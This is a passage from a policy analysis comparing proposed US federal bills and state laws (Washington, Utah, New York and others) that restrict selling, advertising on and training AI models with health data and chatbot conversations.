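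The change is easy to miss because the section-by-section summary in the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* describes the original bill, and The HIPAA Journal's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act Advanced by HELP Committee* (2026) lists the warning about transferred records as if it were still in the bill.

HIPRA keeps a milder safeguard. According to Digital Health Insights, a hospital could require an app to accept the patient's terms of use in writing, but could not use this requirement as an excuse to withhold the records. A careful patient might specify that the app may not train on her records, though most people would need the hospital to suggest this.

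### Liu's doubts about the agencies

Legal scholar Gary Liu thinks HIPRA would fill the gap left by HIPAA only "partly, slowly, and only as far as the rules survive". He writes for the Petrie-Flom Center that, apart from a few direct prohibitions, the bill consists of instructions to HHS and the FTC, which would have 18 months to write the rules.

Liu points to HHS's last attempt to extend health privacy, an April 2024 rule that gave extra protection to reproductive health information in medical records. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that HHS had exceeded its authority and struck the rule down nationwide. The appeal ended that September. Courts have also deferred less to agencies since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, even if an agency's reading is reasonable.

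Liu expects agencies that fear lawsuits to write narrow rules and borrow heavily from HIPAA. HIPAA treats nearly all patient information alike, so the new rules might give a step count the same protection as a fertility log. He would prefer stricter rules for data that reveals more.

The Texas ruling is only moderate evidence against HIPRA. As Liu acknowledges, it was based on the limits of HIPAA itself, whereas HIPRA would expressly tell HHS to write new rules. A judge would struggle to find that HHS lacked the power to require permission for sales if Congress had just ordered it to. Rules based on vague wording, such as the instruction to permit uses that match a person's "reasonable expectations", would be easier to challenge. For example, OpenAI could argue that users expect it to train on their chats because its privacy policy discloses this, while a woman who had asked about her miscarriage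 could reply that she had never read the policy.

Delay is a more certain problem. If HIPRA became law in December 2026, the main privacy rules would be due in June 2028, but HHS took almost six years to finish its last major HIPAA privacy rule. Unlike the Warren–Scanlon bill, HIPRA sets no fallback date for its authorization rule to take effect if the agencies are late. It also has no private right of action, so users could not sue under it. HHS and the FTC would have 180 days after enactment to agree which of them would lead enforcement.

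### HIPRA's prospects in the Senate

HIPRA has been eligible for a vote by the full Senate since August 4. At the end of August, Digital Health Insights found no date for a floor vote and no House version. In late November, IFEBP's *U.S. Legislative Tracker*, which takes its data from Congress, still listed the August 4 steps as the latest action.

The bill has little organized opposition so far. No committee member spoke against it, and Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, became a cosponsor. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the amended bill "a positive step" but "not perfect", according to Paubox's *Senate committee advances privacy bill for non HIPAA health data* (2026). Alston & Bird expects possible resistance from digital health companies, app developers and advertising platforms.

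Time is a bigger obstacle because the bill lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Cassidy is leaving the Senate that month and has other health bills to push. Roll Call's *Cassidy's hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (2026) reported that one of them, on hepatitis C, had stalled over its cost by August.

The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent if no senator objects. It passed another of Cassidy's bills this way around the start of October, according to *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* (Greig, 2026). Hassan had also backed that bill. HIPRA could pass the same way, but the House would then have only a few weeks to consider it.

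HIPRA could also pass as part of a year-end package. Government funding runs out on December 11, and on December 3 Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining a stopgap spending bill with other legislation. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune named the annual defense bill and the farm bill as candidates. In late November, committee leaders were also looking for ways to pay for a possible health care package, according to National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026). HIPRA would fit the subject of a health care package, but it has no House version, and adding it this late would be difficult. If it doesn't pass, Hassan, whose term runs until 2029, could reintroduce it in January.

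### The People-First Chatbot Act's ban on selling chats

Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas, both Democrats, introduced the People-First Chatbot Act on July 9, 2026. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would forbid chatbot providers from selling users' chat logs, including both prompts and replies. Because the ban covers every subject, nobody would have to decide whether a question about metformin, for example, was health data.

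The bill's definition of selling includes making data available to a third party, apparently even for free. It has exceptions for contractors that process data on the provider's behalf, for disclosures that the user directs and consents to, and for information the user has already made public. A direct sale to a life insurer would be illegal. Sending prompts to outside trackers, as nine chatbot websites did in the test by Bekos and colleagues, would also be illegal unless the trackers' owners were working on the chatbot company's behalf.

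The bill has no exception for a bankruptcy or merger, so Character.AI's planned sale of its users' chats would appear to be illegal unless each user directed the company to hand over their history. This requirement would protect people who had forgotten their accounts, but active users might lose conversations they wanted to keep.

The People-First Chatbot Act's ban applies only to companies that create, distribute or offer chatbots. It would not bind Urban, whose extensions copied chats from other companies' websites, or stop a data broker that bought those chats from reselling them. The Warren–Scanlon bill would forbid that resale. It would also protect location data. Under the People-First Chatbot Act, a chatbot company could apparently sell a user's phone location if it left the chat out of the sale.

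Providers could not keep chats for more than five years, and would have to delete them when a user asked. The time limit might change little for companies such as Anthropic, which keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training. Government agencies could force a provider to hand over chats only with a warrant under the federal wiretap law, which is generally harder to get than an ordinary search warrant.

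The bill would also bar providers from claiming that chats are confidential or implying that a licensed health professional is answering. Both bans would apply to a "therapist" character on Character.AI that promised to keep a user's secrets.

### Advertising and training on chats

Providers could not use a chat to choose an ad, tailor it or decide whether to show one. This would end Meta's use of AI chats to target ads and OpenAI's practice of matching ads to ChatGPT conversations. A chatbot could still show everyone the same ad.

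OpenAI now keeps ads out of conversations about a user's own illness, which requires examining the conversation. Read literally, a ban on using chats to decide "whether to display an advertisement" would forbid that safeguard. A woman asking about her miscarriage might then see an ad for car insurance, though not one chosen because of her question. Congress could fix this by allowing providers to use a chat to block an ad.

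To train a model on an adult's chats, a provider would need "affirmative consent". It would have to ask in a separate, plainly worded notice and make refusing at least as easy as agreeing. Accepting general terms of use would not count. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would have to stop training on consumers' chats by default, as King had urged Congress to require. Providers could not charge people more or give them worse service for refusing. The bill would still let providers use chats without consent to test models for risks of harm and to correct any they found.

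The rules for minors are stricter. If a provider knew or should have known that a user was under 18, it could not train on that user's chats at all. It would also need a parent's consent to "process" the chats, which the bill defines as any operation on the data, including analysis and storage. A chatbot has to process a question to answer it, so a 16-year-old could not ask about contraception, or about a violent parent, unless a parent had first consented. Some parents will welcome that, but it could cut off teenagers with the strongest reasons to ask in private, and the bill has no exception for them.

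Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act on March 25, 2026. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the bill would allow chatbot companies to use a minor's prompts only to answer them or to address safety problems, and would ban the companies from showing ads to minors.

### Lawsuits, supporters and likely critics

The FTC, state officials and anyone injured by a violation could sue under the People-First Chatbot Act. For an illegal sale, an injured user could recover actual losses or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The Warren–Scanlon bill has no similar provision for users who can't prove a loss. If a company sold the chats of 100,000 users and each won the $10,000 maximum, the company would owe $1 billion, and a judge could multiply that by five for a deliberate violation. Users would have two years to sue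 from when they discovered the violation or reasonably could have.

The People-First Chatbot Act follows a model that its strongest supporters, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, released in January 2026, mainly for state legislatures. Ben Winters, the federation's AI director, praised the bill in *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) for cutting off "rampant data abuses by most of the big chatbot providers". EPIC (2026) argued that chatbots are products and that companies should be responsible for the harm their chatbots cause, as they would be for a charger that starts a fire. Other endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, Common Sense Media, several parents' groups and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies.

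That comparison with chargers explains the provision most likely to anger the industry, which would let a user injured through a chatbot recover damages even if the company had taken "all reasonable care". Companies would also object to losing conversation-based advertising, which helps pay for free services. Their objection to the liability rule would be fair, because it is unclear what counts as an injury "caused through the use of" a chatbot. But the rule has little to do with health data, and Congress could drop it without weakening the ban on selling chats.

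### The three bills compared

| | Warren–Scanlon bill | HIPRA | People-First Chatbot Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Data brokers and anyone who supplies them | Companies outside HIPAA that control health information, and their service providers | Companies that create, distribute or offer chatbots |
| Data it protects | Health and location data | Health information, including precise location data that suggests a person sought care | Chats on any subject |
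| Selling | Bans sales by brokers and to brokers | Requires written authorization | Bans sales of chats |
| Training AI models | No limits | HHS would write limits | Requires adults' consent and bans training on minors' chats |
| Advertising | No limits on a company's internal use of data | Requires written authorization for marketing | Bans using chats to choose ads |
| Keeping data | No limit | Only as long as reasonably necessary, with deletion within 30 days of a request | Five years at most, with deletion on request |
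| Consent that allows a transfer | Valid authorization | Written authorization that the person can revoke | Affirmative consent to a disclosure the user directs |
| Who enforces it | FTC, state attorneys general and individuals | HHS and the FTC | FTC, state officials and individuals |
| AI wording | Names prompts to an AI system as health data | Calls for rules on data used to train or operate AI models | Covers prompts and replies |
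| State law | Stricter state bans could still apply | Leaves stricter state laws in place | Leaves state laws that are at least as protective |
| Support by party | Democrats and Sanders, an independent | A Republican sponsor, a Democratic cosponsor and a 22–0 committee vote | Two Democratic sponsors |

HIPRA would probably be the easiest of the three to defend against a free-speech challenge, because it follows HIPAA, which the Supreme Court cited favorably in *Sorrell*. The People-First Chatbot Act is more vulnerable because it singles out advertising and chatbot companies. It would let a browser extension maker sell the same conversation that a chatbot company could not.

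HIPRA is also the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor. That could matter even under Democratic majorities because President Trump keeps his veto, as *Democrats' Election Rout Is Poised To Dramatically Reorder Federal Health Policy* (Armour and Seitz, 2026) points out. A bill that began with Cassidy and passed committee unanimously would be harder for him to dismiss as partisan.

Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, also introduced broader privacy bills in 2020 and 2021, which would have covered most kinds of personal data but overridden state privacy laws. Such a federal law could leave some chatbot users worse off if it replaced a stronger state law.

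## State laws on selling health data and chatbot conversations

In Washington State, a chatbot company already needs a user's signed permission to sell her health questions to a life insurer or anyone else. Utah bans such sales by companies that offer mental health chatbots. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would ban them for almost every company not covered by HIPAA, even with the user's permission, but Governor Kathy Hochul had apparently not acted on it by early December 2026.

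### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) took effect for most companies on March 31, 2024. It protects "consumer health data," which is information that someone can reasonably link to a person and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition includes symptoms, medication, location data that suggests a visit to a clinic, and inferences, such as a retailer's guess that a customer is pregnant.

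The act doesn't mention AI prompts. A woman who tells a chatbot that she is eight weeks pregnant has clearly given it health data, but a question about the diabetes drug metformin, with no personal details, is less clear. The user's best argument is that the act covers data identifying someone who is seeking health care services, and defines those services to include any that help a person "learn about" their health. A chatbot that explains metformin arguably provides such a service.

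Washington's rule on sales binds "any person," whether or not the seller counts as a data broker. The seller needs the consumer's signed authorization, which must describe the data, name the buyer and explain how the buyer will use the data. The authorization expires after a year, and the consumer can revoke it sooner. A company may not include it in another document or refuse service to people who won't sign. Under the Warren–Scanlon bill, chatbot users would be protected from such a refusal only if the FTC added that protection.

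Having to name every buyer would seriously hinder a business like the marketing platform Dryburgh searched. If it sold people's health questions to 200 customers, each person's authorization would have to name all 200.

The act also restricts transfers that involve no payment. A company needs separate consent to share health data unless the sharing is necessary for something the consumer requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Because the act defines "collect" to include any processing, a company probably also needs consent to use a health chat to choose an ad.

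Another provision bars anyone from setting up a geofence, a virtual boundary, within 2,000 feet of a place that provides in-person health care in order to track patients, collect their health data or send them health-related ads. The ban applies even if patients consent. It does not restrict tracking anywhere else.

The act exempts data covered by HIPAA or the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act. It also lets a company transfer health data in a merger or bankruptcy if the buyer complies with the act. A buyer of Character.AI could therefore receive Washington users' health chats without their signatures, but it would need their authorization to resell them.

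### The Amazon lawsuit and older wiretap laws

A violation of the act counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general and individuals can enforce, but individuals must show an injury to their "business or property." A woman who was humiliated when a company sold her questions about a miscarriage might have no case unless she also lost money. The Warren–Scanlon bill would let individuals sue without showing this kind of injury.

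Cassaundra Maxwell, a Washington resident, filed the first suit under the act in February 2025. Her complaint accused Amazon of collecting location data through code in more than 10,000 apps made by other companies, according to the HIPAA Journal. Amazon told News From The States that it prohibits app publishers from sending it health data or precise locations, and discards any it receives by accident.

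WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) said that similar suits might follow, depending on how the court ruled. In late May 2025, more than a year after the act took effect, lawyers were still waiting for the first court ruling on how far it reaches, according to Law360's *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025). The case is an imperfect test of the ban on sales, because Maxwell's main complaint is that Amazon tracked her.

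Many plaintiffs have turned to wiretap laws instead. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counts 30 wiretap cases over chatbots in 2025, up from two in 2021. These laws can also apply to health websites. In June 2026 a federal judge let a customer of the pharmacy company Express Scripts pursue a claim that Meta's tracking pixel intercepted his health information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026).

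He sued under California's wiretap law, which is more attractive to lawyers than Washington's act because plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. But wiretap laws concern interception, so they apply poorly to a chatbot company that sells messages its users sent to it.

### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

A Republican legislator sponsored Utah's HB 452, which took effect on May 7, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* traces the law partly to the state's work with a mental health chatbot for students, which Utah had allowed to operate under a special regulatory agreement.

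The law, now part of the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist. It applies only if the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. A "therapist" character on Character.AI would probably qualify. ChatGPT's status is less clear, because people use it for many purposes, from finding recipes to coping with panic attacks.

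A company that supplies such a chatbot may not sell or share a Utah user's health information or "user input" with any third party. User input means anything the user tells the chatbot, so the ban protects a message about a divorce as well as one about depression. The law has three exceptions:

- A health care provider may request the information with the user's consent.
- The company may send it to the user's health plan if the user asks.
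- The company may share it with a contractor that helps run the chatbot, if both follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules.

None of these would let a user agree to sell her conversations to an advertiser. The law also has no exception for a merger or bankruptcy, so a failing therapy app might be unable to transfer its Utah users' chats to a new owner.

The law's three exceptions apply to health information, and none mentions other user input. Read literally, the law would let a therapy app send a message about depression to its cloud host but not a message about the weather. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably read the exception for contractors more broadly.

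It is also unclear which companies the law binds. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025), the law seems to target the company that deals with consumers, but Utah's definition of a "supplier" can include companies that don't. The maker of the AI model behind a therapy app might count as a supplier. The law clearly would not bind a data broker that bought the chats, or an extension maker such as Urban.

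The law also bars a supplier from using what someone types to decide whether to show an ad, which ad to show, or how to tailor it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still show clearly labeled ads that don't depend on the conversation.

Only the state can enforce the law. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order a company to give up what it earned. Fines for selling 1,000 people's chats could reach $2.5 million if each user counted as a separate violation, but only $2,500 if the whole sale counted as one. In that case the fine might be less than the sale price, and the order to give up the proceeds would matter more.

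### New York's second attempt

New York's legislature passed an earlier health privacy bill in 2025. Businesses in health care, technology and finance urged Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026). She vetoed it on December 19, saying its broad definitions could create "significant uncertainty" about what information it covered, according to Awesome Capital's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act* (2025), a repost of a news report. In *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto* (2025), the bill's sponsors accused her of putting "the interests of Big Tech" ahead of New Yorkers.

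New York lawmakers introduced a revised health data privacy bill, S.9269 in the Senate and A.10357 in the Assembly, in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026) reports that they removed wording that businesses had long opposed. The first bill would have made companies wait at least 24 hours before asking a customer for consent. New York Focus' *Lawmakers Take Another Crack at Protecting New Yorkers’ Health Data* (2026) describes new exemptions in the revised bill.

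The Business Council's *S.9269 (Krueger) / A.10357 (Rosenthal)* (2026), a memo from the state's main business lobby, still called the framework "operationally unworkable" despite the changes. The bill also still protects anyone physically present in New York, a provision that Inside Privacy's *New York Governor Vetoes Restrictive Health Privacy Law* had questioned in the first version. A company that doesn't track its users' locations may not know when someone from Ohio is visiting New York.

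New York's new bill, the *New York Health Information Privacy Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), would make it unlawful to sell a person's health information to a third party. The Senate passed it on June 3 and the Assembly on June 4 (ComplianceHub, 2026). The ban has no exception for consent, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Take two* (2026). A chatbot company could not sell a user's question about pregnancy to an insurer even if she agreed in writing.

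New York's sales ban does not cover a merger or bankruptcy in which the buyer takes over some or all of the company's assets. Unlike Washington's exception, New York's does not expressly require the buyer to comply with the law. But the law would still apply directly to a buyer that controlled New Yorkers' health chats, so the buyer could not resell them.

For uses other than sales, a company would need the person's authorization unless the use was "strictly necessary" for one of seven purposes. Advertising is not one of them, so OpenAI would need a user's permission to use her chat about a miscarriage to choose a later ad. The request would have to be in at least 12-point type. If she refused, the company could not ask again for nine months or charge her more for refusing.

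Training on health chats would be harder to judge, because the permitted purposes include "developing" and "improving" a product the user has requested. OpenAI could argue that training on health questions improves ChatGPT. Users could reply that the training isn't strictly necessary, since ChatGPT works for people who have opted out of it.

The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 per violation, six times Utah's maximum, and recover a company's profits from the violation. He or she would have six years from learning of a violation to bring a case. Individuals could not sue under the law.

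On November 4, Hochul still had to decide on 388 of the year's 759 bills, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). By November 23, she had signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in her latest batch, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). In early December, the New York Civil Liberties Union's page *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills* still asked supporters to lobby for the health bill. If Hochul signs it in December, it will take effect in June 2027.

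In October, New York's governor signed a law restricting chatbots for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), but in November she vetoed a bill requiring AI services to warn users that the answers may be wrong. She could also sign the health bill in return for the legislature's promise to amend it next year. Clark counts at least five such deals in the November batch of bills.

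### State bills on chatbot conversations

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. In August, when it listed 98 bills in 34 states, it also listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, including some from 2025.

Most state chatbot laws have little to do with selling data. Eichen and Leong (2026) find in *Chatbot laws* that the laws are broadly similar, requiring companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI, follow safety rules and protect minors. A company could have its chatbot remind users every three hours that it isn't human and still sell what they tell the chatbot.

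One of the most direct proposals is in Pennsylvania, where two Democratic state representatives, Melissa Shusterman and Michael Schlossberg, announced a bill in October 2025 that would prohibit chatbot companies from selling or sharing user information, according to The Keystone's *Do AI chatbots sell user data?*. The bill would also ban covert product promotion. The representatives had not yet published the text, so any exceptions were unknown. The tracker, which lists bills that have passed at least one chamber, did not include the proposal in August.

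New Jersey's A5607 has advanced a little further, with an Assembly committee approving it on October 19, 2026. EPIC says it would limit the use of personal data for training, targeted ads and profiling, and make it easier for people to sue over harm from chatbots. It is based on the same model bill as the federal People-First Chatbot Act. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) says the model bill "does not outlaw chatbots."

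Michigan's SB 760 has passed one chamber. According to Gluck and Fryc, it would restrict training and the collection or sharing of data, and both individuals and the attorney general could enforce it.

### Google and other companies in the state capitols

Technology companies have tried to shape these laws as well as block them. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, NPR, September 2026) reported that companies were trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

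Exemptions like these could greatly weaken a privacy rule. If a state banned the sale of chats with "companion" chatbots but exempted general assistants, the ban would protect someone who asked a companion chatbot playing a doctor about their health, but not someone who asked a general assistant the same question.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines a group of very similar bills and finds loopholes in how they define a child user. Arizona's version limited some duties to an "account holder who is a minor," which would leave out children who use a free chatbot without an account. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to these provisions, but for different reasons.

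In New York, trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against a bill requiring AI accuracy warnings. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that the groups warned of constitutional problems and that Hochul cited similar concerns in her veto. She may have had these concerns regardless of the lobbying, since the bill applied even to AI-generated fiction. The same objection would be weaker against the health data bill, which regulates what companies do with data, not what chatbots must say.

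### What the Warren–Scanlon bill would leave in place

The Warren–Scanlon bill's preemption clause would leave stricter state bans in force. A company can usually obey both federal and state rules by following the stricter one. For example, a chatbot company that wanted to sell a Seattle woman's health questions directly to a life insurer would still need the authorization Washington requires.

The table compares the state measures with the federal bill. Its entries apply when the data identifies someone the state law protects and nobody has signed an authorization.

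| Transfer or use | Washington | Utah | New York, if signed | Warren–Scanlon bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot company sells a health chat to a life insurer | Illegal | Illegal for mental health chatbots | Illegal | Generally legal |
| An extension maker sells copied health chats to a cereal company | Illegal | Not covered | Illegal | Unclear |
| A data broker sells names of people with depression | Illegal | Not covered | Illegal | Illegal |
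| A data broker sells a phone's trips to a coffee shop | Generally not covered | Not covered | Generally not covered | Illegal |
| A chatbot company uses a health chat to choose an ad | Requires consent | Illegal for mental health chatbots | Illegal | Legal |
| A bankrupt chatbot company transfers health chats to a buyer that will run the service | Legal if the buyer complies with the act | Apparently illegal for mental health chatbots | Legal | Probably legal |

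The federal bill would add the most protection in states with no comparable law. Even in Washington State, it would protect location data unconnected to health care and make private lawsuits easier to bring.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The clause could not protect state laws from a different act of Congress. In spring 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. California state senator Steve Padilla said of the moratorium that he couldn't think of a "more irresponsible or stupid thing to do" (Axios, *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms*, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July, and Padilla's chatbot bill became law in the fall.

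President Trump then tried to limit state regulation without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so each law remains in force unless a judge blocks it or Congress overrides it. In April, TVW's *Washington to Washington* (2026), a program on Washington State's public affairs channel, described the president as still trying to limit state rules.

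Congress has not passed a general override of state laws, but it has worked on narrower chatbot standards. Gluck and Fryc report that the House had passed the KIDS Act by August 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the package includes a federal standard for chatbots used by minors, with disclosures, breaks after three hours and mental health safeguards. If the standard replaced state rules on those subjects, it would affect many of the new chatbot laws but have little direct effect on Washington's ban on selling health data.

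A broad moratorium on AI laws would threaten Utah's ban more than Washington's, because Utah's law applies only to AI, while Washington's applies to any company that sells health data, whether it runs a chatbot or a pharmacy website. States that want their protections for chats to survive a future federal override may therefore do better to put them in a general privacy law.

### Whether bans on sale work

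Washington's law has changed companies' written policies. Anthropic, for example, has a separate, stricter policy for residents of Washington and states with similar laws. But stricter policies aren't evidence that fewer companies are selling data.

The Urban case is discouraging. Urban's extension began copying chats 15 months after Washington's ban took effect, and it almost certainly had users in the state. The law evidently didn't deter the company from building a business around people's chats, and no regulator discovered the copying. However, the case doesn't prove an illegal sale, because it is still unclear what Urban passed on.

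A ban can still help once someone discovers a sale. The FTC's deception case against GoodRx depended on a broken promise, but Washington's attorney general could ask for the signed authorizations, which both seller and buyer must keep for six years. If neither had one, the sale would be illegal unless an exemption applied. New York's outright ban would be even simpler to enforce, because no signature could make a sale legal.

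The best test would be to repeat Kim's study of mental health data by asking the same brokers for the names of people with depression in Washington and in neighboring Idaho. If the brokers offered the Idaho names but refused to sell the Washington ones, that would be good evidence that the ban was working.
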